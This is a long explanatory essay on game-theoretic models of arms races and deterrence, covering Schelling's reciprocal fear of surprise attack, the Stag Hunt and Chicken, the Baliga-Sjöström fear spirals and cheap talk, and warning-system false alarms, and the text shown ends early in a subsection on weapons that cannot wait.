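# How rational rivals produce dangerous outcomes: structural causes of danger in arms races, deterrence and AI competition

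## What it means for a system to fail when its members are rational

A structural explanation of a war or an arms race traces the danger to how the parties' decisions depend on one another, and does not require the people deciding to be malicious or stupid. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the idea much of its modern form around 1960. Later writers applied it to crises, arms build-ups and failed negotiations, and more recently to the competition to develop advanced AI. They argue that leaders who reason well, and who all want to avoid a disaster, can still cause one.

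*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) uses a burglary to show how two rational people can reach an outcome that neither wants. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to fire first, and the burglar can see that too. Either may end up shooting in self-defence, although neither would have shot for any other reason.

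The two men need not be deeply hostile to each other. Schelling pointed out that if two business partners are each a little tempted to run off with the joint funds, and each suspects that the other suspects him, their problem has the same logical form as that of two states afraid of surprise attack.

Stating the claim exactly requires three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A choice is individually rational if it best serves the chooser's aims, given what the chooser believes others will do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. An outcome is collectively worse (economists call it Pareto-inferior) if every party prefers another outcome that they could have reached together.

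An outcome can be an equilibrium without being good. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling (1978) gives the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging. A system fails when its equilibrium is collectively worse for its members than another achievable outcome.

### Three games

Much of the writing on war and arms races draws on three small games. In each, two parties choose simultaneously between restraint and defection, such as leaving a weapon unbuilt or building it. Each cell below lists the row party's ranking of the outcome, then the column party's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

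**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Other restrains | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the story behind the first table, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. *A Primer on Game Theory*, a W. W. Norton textbook supplement, sets the prison terms at one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Talking shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever his accomplice does, from one year to none if the accomplice stays silent and from ten years to five if he talks. The only equilibrium is therefore that both talk, and each serves five years instead of the one he would have served if both had stayed silent.

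The failure here comes from temptation, which trust does not remove, because a prisoner who is certain of his accomplice's silence still does better by talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only his own payoffs to see that talking is better, so better intelligence about a rival's preferences would not help. Even two parties with generous goals can reach the same bad outcome if the payoffs, measured by those goals, fall in the same order.

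**Stag Hunt**

| | Other restrains | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Stag Hunt is named after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which men hunting a deer must all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. Restraint here means staying at one's post, and defection means going after the hare. Joint restraint is everyone's first choice, and it is an equilibrium because nobody gains by deserting a partner who stays. But joint defection is also an equilibrium, because a hunter whose partner has left can't catch the deer alone and does better by chasing a hare too.

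Skyrms (2001) illustrates the risk with numbers in *The Stag Hunt*. Suppose a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share in a successful deer hunt is worth 4, and hunting deer alone is worth nothing. If a hunter thinks his partner will stay with probability *p*, hunting deer is worth 4*p* to him on average, so he should do it only if *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to stay or go expects 2 from the deer and takes the hare. Cooperation fails here because the hunters lack assurance that their partners will stay. Norton gives the example of two states with troops on a shared border. Both would be safer if both pulled back, since an accident would be less likely, but neither wants to pull back alone. Schelling's householder and burglar are also in a Stag Hunt, given the payoffs he assigned them.

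*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists some reasons a hunter might expect his partner to abandon a stag hunt, even though catching the stag together is the partner's first choice. The partner might not understand the situation, might lose self-control when he sees a rabbit, or might doubt a third member of the party. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because a hunter who hears that others doubt him has more reason to expect them to leave. Jervis thought the same could happen among states even if all of them were content with the status quo.

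Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the players did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash replied that this was no evidence against defecting in a single round. Skyrms worked out how repetition changes the game. Suppose both players score 3 in a round when both show restraint and 2 when both defect, while a lone defector scores 4 and the other player 1. Suppose also that there is always a 60 per cent chance of another round, so that play lasts two and a half rounds on average. One strategy is to defect in every round. Another is to show restraint until the other player defects, and to defect in every round after that. Two players who both use the second strategy average 7.5 points each. A constant defector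 who meets one of them scores 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average of 7. Constant defection therefore scores worse against a partner who will retaliate, but it still scores better against another constant defector (5 against 4). The choice between the two strategies is now a Stag Hunt, because each player's best choice depends on what the other does.

**Chicken**

| | Other gives way | Other stands firm |
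|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Stand firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Each would rather lose face than crash, so a driver should swerve if he is sure the other will stand firm, and drive on if he is sure the other will swerve. The game therefore has two equilibria, each with a winner and a loser, and in neither case would another outcome be better for both drivers. Writers on strategy commonly use this contest of nerve as a model of nuclear crises.

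Two rational drivers can still crash, partly because nothing in the game determines which of them will lose. Suppose that both score 0 if both swerve, that a lone winner scores 1 and a lone loser −1, and that each scores −10 if they crash. There is then a third equilibrium, in which each driver stands firm at random one time in ten. Against such an opponent, swerving and standing firm both score −0.1 on average (standing firm has nine chances in ten of gaining 1 and one in ten of losing 10), so neither driver can do better by changing his strategy. They crash once in a hundred meetings on average, and both do worse than the 0 they would score by agreeing to swerve.

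Deciding which game a real situation resembles can be harder than solving the game. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off; and if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money to stay where it was. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noted that Nicholson never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither side would build. We cannot tell which game this was without knowing how Britain ranked that outcome. If Britain preferred it to building alone, this was a Stag Hunt, and a credible understanding with Russia might have been enough to keep both from building. If not, Britain would have been tempted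 to build even if it were sure that Russia would not.

Some political scientists think that the games mislead more often than they help. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem, and that scholars need a better account of how states enforce agreements without an authority above them. This is a fair objection to deriving policy directly from a payoff table. The games still establish the narrower point that a bad outcome for everyone does not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

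### Telling structural danger from other kinds

Calling an arms race or the international system irrational can mean that each member does worse, by its own standard, than it could have done. The system itself has no aims, so it cannot fail to serve them. This judgment doesn't require adding one side's losses to the other's or deciding from outside what either ought to want, but it does require specifying who the members are. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five-year sentences are a failure for the two prisoners but a success for the prosecutor.

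Structural danger is danger that would remain if every decision maker were replaced by someone who had the same aims, weapons and information but reasoned without error. The replacements would not be all-knowing, so they could still be unsure what a rival intends.

Suppose the householder forgets that his son is due home late, takes him for a burglar and shoots. A flawless reasoner would have remembered, so the fault lay in the reasoning. Asking whether better reasoning would have prevented the harm is not enough to tell the other cases apart. A burglar who came to kill is just as deadly if he reasons perfectly, but he gets the outcome he wanted, and his aggressive aim explains it. If the gun goes off when the householder trips on the stairs, the shot is a mechanical accident. Nobody's choice led to it, and good reasoning at the moment of decision would not have prevented it. In the structural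 case, which Schelling described, both men think clearly and would prefer that nobody fired, but one of them fires on purpose.

In practice the causes mix. A small chance that one side will blunder, or that its equipment will fail, can give a rational opponent a reason to strike first. Schelling formally modeled the burglary to find out when this happens.

The test also gives different results for the three games. Flawless reasoners who play the Prisoner's Dilemma once will defect, so the danger remains in full. But each player most prefers to be the only one who defects, which is why Jervis saw offensive as well as defensive motives in that game. A critic could therefore partly blame what the players want. In the Stag Hunt, nobody wants to take advantage of anybody else, but the danger is only a possibility, because flawless reasoners who trust one another will get their deer. The reasons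 Jervis gave for distrust were mostly doubts about other people's understanding or self-control, so much of the fear might disappear if the new leaders all knew that their rivals had been replaced too. To test real situations fairly, the replacement has to leave each leader as unsure of the others as before.

The distinction between aims and fears is old. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (his word for distrust) and glory, which make men attack for gain, safety and reputation respectively. Like the householder, Hobbes reasoned that where men distrust one another, no way of securing oneself is "so reasonable as anticipation", by which he meant mastering others before they can become a threat. But he placed all three causes in human nature. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) traces the more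 fully structural view to Rousseau, who held that people are naturally peaceable and that conflict began when circumstances pushed them into regular contact. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who founded the structural school of international relations, took the stag hunt from Rousseau. Clarkson calls this picture of war tragic in the strict sense, because the suffering contradicts the motives of those who cause it.

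### Rationality as a benchmark

None of this requires believing that leaders are rational, and Schelling did not believe it. In the opening chapter of his 1960 book, he assumed that the parties to a conflict calculate their advantage by a consistent set of values. He admitted that this assumption seriously limits the results, which might be a good approximation of actual behaviour or a caricature of it. He defended it as productive because theorists can put themselves in the participants' position, work out how a consistent participant would act, and use the answer as a benchmark for studying what people do.

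Schelling also described rationality as "a collection of attributes" rather than a single scale, so decision makers can fall short of it in different ways. Their values may be inconsistent, their calculations may be wrong, or messages may reach them garbled or not at all. Sometimes what looks like irrationality is only the result of a collective decision by people who want different things. Schelling wrote that Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor may all have been irrational in some way, but hardly in the same way. A theorist can build some of these defects into a model of rational choice, for instance as a fixed probability of error or of loss of control.

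This complicates the flawless-reasoner test, as do philosophers' doubts about what should count as rational. Better calculation does not resolve a cabinet's disagreement over its aims. Removing a defect can also leave a person worse off, because several of the attributes that make up rationality are handicaps in a conflict. For example, a man who cannot hear a threat or get at his own money is hard to extort. Schelling's example from ordinary politics was the secret ballot, which makes it pointless to threaten voters because they cannot prove how they voted.

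## Fear of being attacked first

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, found that in the simplest case a slight suspicion between the householder and the burglar need not end in a killing, provided both men calculate correctly and understand the position they are in. This holds even though each man's suspicion gives the other a further reason to shoot. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book.

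### When both sides can see the risk

Schelling first tried assigning a separate probability to each layer of suspicion: the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, the chance that the burglar thinks the householder wants to shoot, and so on. He gave this up because each probability had to be guessed independently of the others, and a frightened person has time for only a few guesses. He needed a model in which one or two fixed quantities determined all the later layers.

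The model in *The Strategy of Conflict* starts from these payoffs, with the row party's listed first:

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Both sides like peace best, and a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much as peace. To bring in fear, Schelling gave each side a fixed probability, *P*, of attacking even though it should not. He left open what *P* stands for. It could be the chance that a leader is irrational, that somebody launches the force by mistake, or that a side's true preferences differ from those in the table. He assumed that both sides know both probabilities because he wanted to find out whether a known risk of attack would create further fear.

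Suppose *P* is 0.2 on each side. If both decide to hold back, the chance that neither attacks is 0.64 (0.8 times 0.8). Each side is as likely to gain 0.5 from its own mistake as to lose 0.5 from the other's, so those cases cancel out. A double mistake is worth nothing, so joint restraint is worth 0.64. A side that decides to attack gains 0.5 if the other holds back, which happens eight times in ten, so attacking is worth 0.4. Neither side has a reason to attack. If *P* is 0.8 on each side, however, joint restraint is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides attack and get nothing, although a binding agreement to hold back would have left them slightly better off.

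The point at which restraint breaks down is easy to derive. Write *h* for the value of a successful surprise and −*h* for the victim's loss. Against an opponent who means to hold back but will attack anyway with probability *P*, holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. The first exceeds the second by 1 − *h* − *P*. Restraint is therefore the better choice as long as

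*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If a successful surprise were worth nine tenths as much as peace, any risk above one in ten would make both sides attack. A side's own probability of attacking by mistake does not affect its decision, because its decision has no effect when it makes that mistake.

The important part of the result is that, below the limit, fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack any more likely. At *P* = 0.2 each side attacks two times in ten, and at 0.49 it attacks 49 times in a hundred, exactly as often as it would if nobody were afraid. Once *P* reaches the limit, that fear makes both sides certain to attack, as they are at 0.51. Schelling called this an all-or-none effect and contrasted it with the "multiplier" he had set out to find.

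This is because both men can make the same calculation. If each can see that the other's known risk of firing is too low to justify shooting first, neither has to worry about a shot fired in self-defence, or about the other worrying about one. Schelling checked this by letting the players take turns, with each turn representing one more cycle of "he thinks I think". The number of turns made no difference as long as the total risk of an irrational attack stayed the same.

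Only one side has to be over the limit for both to attack. Suppose the burglar's *P* is 0.6 and the householder's is 0.2. If the burglar means to hold back, the householder gets 0.12 on average from restraint and 0.2 from attacking, so he attacks. The burglar expects this and attacks too, and they both get zero. The householder would do better if he were visibly unable to surprise the burglar. Attacking would then gain him nothing, restraint would be worth 0.08 to him, and both men could hold back. Schelling compared this with two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

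Later writers often cite Schelling's burglar as the classic account of fear that feeds on itself. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), for example, credits Schelling with the first clear statement of the argument that a small chance of aggression sets off an escalating cycle of pessimism. He stated it as a hunch to be tested, but the cycle never started when the players were rational and the risks were publicly known.

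He could produce it by changing how the players decide. Suppose that the householder shoots out of nervousness instead of calculation, and that he gets more nervous the more likely he thinks the burglar is to shoot. The burglar behaves the same way. Each man's fear now makes him more likely to fire, which frightens the other man and makes him more likely to fire too. As an invented example, suppose each man's chance of firing is 5 per cent plus half of the other's. Both chances then settle at 10 per cent, double what they would be if neither man responded to the other. If each man instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50 per cent.

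A nervous man becomes more likely to shoot as the danger grows, whereas a calculating man either decides to shoot or decides not to. Schelling found it hard to imagine a rational person looking again at the burglar and adjusting the odds of a random draw that decides whether he shoots. But he saw two cases in which rational decision makers might behave as if they were nervous. In the first, a committee votes on whether to attack. Its members have different thresholds for voting yes and some are absent by chance, so a majority for attacking becomes more likely as the perceived danger rises. In the second, a government relies on an imperfect warning system.

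### Why peace is only one of the possible outcomes

The all-or-none result depends on Schelling's explicit assumption that if both players see that joint restraint is the best outcome for both of them, they will recognise it as the solution and choose it. He thought this required fairly modest rationality, but admitted that the assumption becomes doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

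The assumption matters a lot because joint attack, like joint defection in any Stag Hunt, is also an equilibrium. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analyse a modern version of the game in which each side is either normal or a type that always attacks. They allow the gain from surprise, *g*, to differ from the loss to the victim, *l*, and find that peace can be an equilibrium only if each side puts the chance that the other always attacks at or below (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). When *g* and *l* both equal *h*, this limit is Schelling's 1 − *h*. Joint attack is the only equilibrium above the limit, and even below it, where peace is also an equilibrium, the payoffs do not force the players to choose peace.

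Laboratory evidence gives Schelling's premise only partial support. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts without being able to talk first. For each version of the game, it calculated the highest probability of a partner defecting at which cooperation is still worthwhile. With Schelling's payoffs this number is again 1 − *h*. In the two versions where it was above 0.5, most people were cooperating by the eighth round. In versions where it was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share cooperating in that round ranged from none to 90 per cent. Within the same riskier version, some groups reached perfect cooperation while others abandoned it. Attitudes to risk did not explain the failures to cooperate.

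People often fail to reach an outcome that they can all see is best, even when the experimenter has not placed any irrational attackers among them. Governments can speak to each other and these laboratory subjects could not, so the subjects are a poor model for governments. But the findings suggest that peace is impossible beyond Schelling's threshold and may fail well short of it simply because each side is unsure what the other will choose.

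Peace can be easier to keep when rivals move in turn than when they move simultaneously. Acemoglu and Wolitzky considered a game in which one side acts first and the other sees something of what it did before replying. If the second side sees perfectly, a first mover who attacks can expect an attack in return, while one who holds back shows that it is not an inveterate attacker and can expect restraint from any normal opponent. With Schelling's payoffs, joint attack then stops being an equilibrium whenever the first mover thinks the chance of facing an inveterate attacker is below two thirds. With the same payoffs, the advantage over simultaneous moves disappears if the second side would mistake restraint for an attack more than a third of the time.

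### When each side's doubts are its own

Schelling could not derive a spiral of mutual fear from calculating players who know exactly how dangerous the other side is. Baliga and Sjöström showed that the spiral can arise when players are unsure of this, as governments usually are.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. If neither does, both score 0. A government that arms incurs a cost, *c*, but makes a small gain if its rival stays unarmed. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *d*. The cost of arming includes both money and what a leader would have to give up elsewhere, and it can be low because building weapons pleases an important constituency or brings prestige. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. It knows only the probability distribution of the rival's cost, which is independent of its own.

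A government whose cost is below the small gain will arm whatever its rival does. Almost every other government would rather that nobody armed, but will arm if it thinks the danger is high enough. If it believes that its rival will arm with probability *p*, it arms when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × gain + *p* × *d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gain from arming alone is 0.05, and *d* is 1.25. Five per cent of governments then arm whatever they expect their rival to do. A government that knows this faces at least a 5 per cent chance that its rival will arm, so it arms too if its cost is below 0.11. That raises the chance of facing an armed rival to at least 11 per cent, so governments with costs below 0.18 also arm. In each round of reasoning, the share that arms is 0.05 plus (*d* − 0.05) times the share in the previous round.

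| Round of reasoning | Share arming if *d* is 1.25 | Share arming if *d* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 37% | 15% |
| 6 | 50% | 16% |
| 7 | 65% | 17% |
| 8 | 82% | 18% |
| 9 | 100% | 18% |
| Eventually | 100% | 20% |

In the middle column, the only equilibrium is for every government to arm. A government with a cost of 0.5 would arm only if it thought the chance of facing an armed rival was above 37.5 per cent, so the 5 per cent of governments that are truly aggressive would not be enough to make it arm. It arms because of the governments in between, most of which are also arming out of fear. Leaders reach this decision by anticipating what their rivals will do, before any government has acted. With these costs and this loss, everyone still arms even if only one government in a thousand would do so regardless.

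The spread of fear depends on whether there are enough governments at each step to frighten the next. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a "multiplier condition": *F*(*c*) × *d* must be at least *c* at every level of cost, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost below *c*. This means that if all governments with lower costs arm, a government's expected loss from staying unarmed is at least as large as its cost of arming. The 2004 model assumes that no cost exceeds *d*, so evenly spread costs satisfy the condition.

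The condition fails when low costs are rare. Suppose the share of governments with a cost below *c* is *c* squared, and keep the gain at 0.05 and the loss at 1.25. Then only one government in 400 arms regardless of what its rival does, and fear leads only a few more to arm, bringing the total to about one in 350. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, but so is restraint by nearly everyone.

*Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) sets out the later version of the model needed for the right-hand column of the table. When *d* is 0.8, a government with a cost above 0.8 would not arm even if its rival were certain to. These committed doves start a downward spiral. Suppose that a government first assumes every rival will arm. It soon sees that the doves will not, so the share can be no higher than 80 per cent. If the chance of facing an armed rival is 80 per cent, only 65 per cent of governments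 want to arm. If it is 65 per cent, only 54 per cent do, and the figure keeps falling towards 20. Hopeful reasoning also leads to 20 per cent, which is the only equilibrium. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) calls the upward spiral vicious and the downward one benign. A modest change in how much an unarmed state stands to lose can decide which spiral prevails.

The doubt has this effect only if each government's cost is private. Suppose everybody learned that government A had a cost of 0.5. Government B would then know that A was not aggressive. A would face only the 5 per cent risk that B was aggressive, and could safely stay unarmed, so there would be an equilibrium in which A stayed unarmed and B armed only if it was aggressive. Each government must also be quite unsure of the other's cost. If each knew the other's cost almost exactly, and that cost was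 moderate, too few governments would have costs low enough to start the spiral.

This mechanism is Baliga and Sjöström's answer to Jervis, who had argued that arms spirals occur partly because the leaders caught up in them do not understand them. They agreed that if everyone knew the game was a Stag Hunt, it would be hard to see why rational governments could not refrain from arming. But the leaders in their model understand the spiral perfectly, and they arm because they follow its logic through. They lack only a piece of information about their rival, which reasoning could not supply. An arms race of this sort is therefore structural by the flawless-reasoner test. The model does not establish whether real leaders' estimates of their rivals are as sound as it assumes.

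Doubts can have such large effects even when they are not independent. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied players who each get a slightly inaccurate reading of the same fact. In their example, which Morris and Shin (2000) work through in *Global Games*, two players decide whether to invest in a project. Investing is worth *θ* if both do it and *θ* − 1 if only one does, and staying out is worth nothing. If both players knew *θ* exactly, any value between 0 and 1 would allow two equilibria. With a small error in each reading there is only one, in which a player invests if his own reading is above one half. A player who reads a value below 0 stays out whatever his partner does. One who reads a value just above 0 thinks there is almost an even chance that his partner's reading is below 0, so he stays out too, which gives a player with a slightly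 higher reading reason to stay out, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1, above which a player always invests, and the two meet at one half. However small the error, each player makes the choice that would be best if his partner were equally likely to invest or stay out. Applied to Schelling's payoffs, that rule recommends attacking whenever a successful surprise is worth more than half as much as peace, even if outright aggressors are extremely rare.

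Baliga and Sjöström doubted that this describes many real conflicts, because tiny errors leave each player almost certain of the other's payoffs, while hostile states can be very uncertain about each other. Both approaches still imply that leaders with different information can be driven to an outcome that leaders with identical information could avoid. According to *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk*, larger stocks of weapons always make peace easier to sustain in a model where both sides know everything, but can make it easier or harder once each side has its own information.

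All of these results concern situations in which one side's aggression gives the other more reason to be aggressive, whereas in Chicken it gives the other a reason to back down. Baliga points out that in Chicken, fear of meeting a committed hawk makes cautious players give way, which emboldens the less cautious. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), which derives both patterns from a simple bargaining game, aggression provokes aggression when fighting would do little damage and the advantage of moving first is large, and otherwise tends to deter it. The burglar example therefore fits a crisis in which surprise might win the war better than one in which any war would ruin both sides.

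### Whether talking can stop the spiral

If arms races come from doubts about a rival's preferences, governments could try to prevent them by asking each other. The main objection is that the answers would be worthless, because every government in the model wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and so should give the same reassuring reply. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that communication is particularly difficult in a Stag Hunt for this reason. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they don't bind the sender or directly affect anyone's payoffs.

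Baliga and Sjöström confirmed that everyone would still arm if governments simply told the truth, those with low costs announcing that they were hawks and the rest that they were doves. But they found another equilibrium in which talk lets some governments stay unarmed. In it, the very tough governments, which have the lowest costs, and the normal ones, which have the highest, both say "dove". Only the fairly tough ones in between say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", neither arms. If only one does, both arm. If both say "dove", very tough governments arm and normal ones stay unarmed.

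Each group has a reason to keep to this pattern. A very tough government will arm anyway and wants its rival unarmed, and posing as a dove gives it the best chance of that. A normal government would be drawn into more arms races if it said "hawk". A fairly tough government is willing to do whatever its rival does, and it most wants to avoid guessing wrong. If it says "hawk", it knows what its rival will do, because a rival that also said "hawk" will stay unarmed and one that said "dove" will arm.

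The talk stops the spiral by getting the governments between normal and very tough, whose fear would have carried it to the next step, to identify themselves. A normal government that has just exchanged friendly messages therefore knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. As long as very tough governments are uncommon, the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

In the earlier example, with evenly spread costs, a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 1.25, everyone arms if governments cannot communicate. If they can, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the same numbers gives an equilibrium with 19 per cent of governments very tough, 17 per cent fairly tough and 64 per cent normal. Neither side arms in 44 per cent of encounters, both do in 32 per cent, and in the remaining 24 per cent a very tough government arms alone against a normal one that believed it. If the gain from arming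 alone falls to 0.001, neither side arms in 86 per cent of encounters. As the gain approaches zero and truly aggressive governments become very rare, the chance of an arms race also approaches zero.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that in every equilibrium where talk helps, some governments that trust their rivals are cheated, because an aggressive government will never reveal its intentions while it can gain from an unarmed victim. Even so, every type of government does better on average than it would without talk.

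They matched the three strategies to historical cases. Britain tried a sincere dovish approach to Germany over battleships in 1912, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hawkish line. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of its own, and Hitler, who did not intend to keep to it, was playing the false dove. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty. These cases illustrate the strategies but are weak evidence for the model, because it is easy to sort leaders into sincere and insincere once we know what they did next.

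*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives a less hopeful answer. In its model, two states are uncertain about the balance between attack and defence in current military technology, which is the same for both. If attack has the advantage, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if defence does, they are in a Stag Hunt. Each state gets a reading of the balance that may be slightly wrong. A state whose reading favours defence strongly enough can be certain that the game is a Stag Hunt, certain that its rival is certain of this, and so on for several more layers. Cooperation still fails, because at some layer the state is no longer certain.

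Suppose that each of two rival states will cooperate only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will. One state sees the balance exactly, while the other's reading may be off by up to some maximum error. A state whose reading is low enough is sure to defect. To cooperate, its rival must therefore be at least 75 per cent sure that the reading is not that low, the first state must be at least 75 per cent sure that its rival is this confident, and so on. Each layer adds half the maximum error to the reading a state needs to cooperate. The layers never end, so no reading is high enough and both states always defect. Acharya and Ramsay present the infinite layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them.

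Talk does not produce cooperation in the main cases that could be solved. If only one state can speak, neither ever cooperates, however many messages the speaker can choose from. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, the result is the same, provided that a state loses little enough by betraying a cooperative partner instead of cooperating. The results differ from those of Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model because the states are unsure about different things. In that model, governments have private costs, so some care more about matching their rival and others more about keeping it unarmed, which gives them reasons to say different things. Here the states are unsure about a shared fact about technology, so their motives do not diverge in this way, and they have no reason to tell the truth.

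Acharya and Ramsay warned that their result does not prove that trust between states is impossible in general. It requires defection to be the safer choice when a partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If cooperation is the safer choice, they found that states with high enough readings can cooperate. Anyone recommending talks would therefore first want to know whether the two sides doubt each other's intentions or what their weapons can do. Baliga and Sjöström noted that talks cannot remove fear caused by a faulty warning system, even when both sides are sincere, because the rival does not want a false alarm either.

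## False alarms and pressure to act quickly

In the second half of his chapter on surprise attack, Schelling did produce a spiral of fear among calculating players by giving both sides a warning system. A government that watches for enemy bombers has to decide how much evidence of a raid justifies hitting back, and that decision also determines how likely it is to start a war by mistake.

### Choosing how often to be wrong

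Radar operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and launch a "retaliation" that starts a war. In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling treated these errors as a trade-off. Spending more on the warning system can reduce both, but with any given system, operators who act on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks and mistake more seagulls for planes.

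Let *R* be the chance that a side detects an attack in time, *B* the chance that a false alarm makes it attack, and *A* the baseline chance that it attacks unprovoked for some other reason. Its total chance of attacking when it should not is *P* = *A* + *B* − *AB*. As before, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and a war in which nobody is surprised is worth 0. Surprise now succeeds only if the victim's warning system fails. If a prime marks the rival's numbers, the game is worth this much to a side on average:

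*V* = (1 − *P*)(1 − *P*′) + *P*(1 − *P*′)*h*(1 − *R*′) − *P*′(1 − *P*)*h*(1 − *R*).

The first term is the chance of peace. The second is the gain from catching a rival whose system fails, and the third is the loss from being caught.

In a worked example, *A* is 0.05, *h* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.1 times *R* squared. A system that caught every raid would set off a mistaken attack one time in ten, and one that caught half of them would do so one time in forty. Each side picks the *R* that is best for itself, given the other's choice, and both settle at about 0.54. Beyond that point, a side that increased detection slightly would lose more from false alarms than it would gain from avoiding surprises.

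| | Chance of detecting an attack | Chance of a false alarm | Total chance of attacking by mistake | Value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning systems | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Each side's best choice | 54% | 3.0% | 7.8% | 0.85 |
| Each side's best choice if false alarms are half as common at every level of detection | 82% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 0.84 |

Both sides end up worse off than if neither had a warning system. Each considers the harm its false alarms could do to itself but ignores the danger they pose to the other. Each accepts a false-alarm risk of 3 per cent, partly to guard against the other's false alarms. If the rival detected attacks just as well but never had a false alarm, a side would do best to accept a risk of only 1.2 per cent. This mutual reinforcement is the multiplier that Schelling had been looking for, although he noted that it can be weak or even reverse.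 A rival who detects attacks well is harder to surprise, which makes a mistaken attack worse for the side that launches it and gives that side a reason to be careful.

Schelling identified the result as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only one side had a warning system, that side would set *R* at about 0.96, since a mistaken attack on a rival with no warning would at least succeed. The game would be worth 0.92 to that side and 0.72 to the other. An agreement to make warning systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends heavily on how long officers will wait to be sure, which the other side cannot see. Breaking the agreement might also start a war, which would make penalties pointless. Schelling thought a complete ban might be easier to check, since each side might be able to see whether the other had a warning system.

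Better technology does not always help, as Schelling warned. In the last row of the table, both sides use the improved system to detect more attacks, and they get slightly more false alarms than before.

Warning systems make deliberate attack less attractive, a benefit the table leaves out. They raise the value of *P* at which restraint breaks down from 1 − *h*, or 20 per cent here, to 1 − *h*(1 − *R*), or about 64 per cent. If the baseline risk were 25 per cent instead of 5, removing the systems would lead both sides to attack deliberately.

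### Weapons that cannot wait

In the model, an alarm leads straight to an attack. A real government can wait and check the alarm, provided enough of its forces would survive if the alarm were true.

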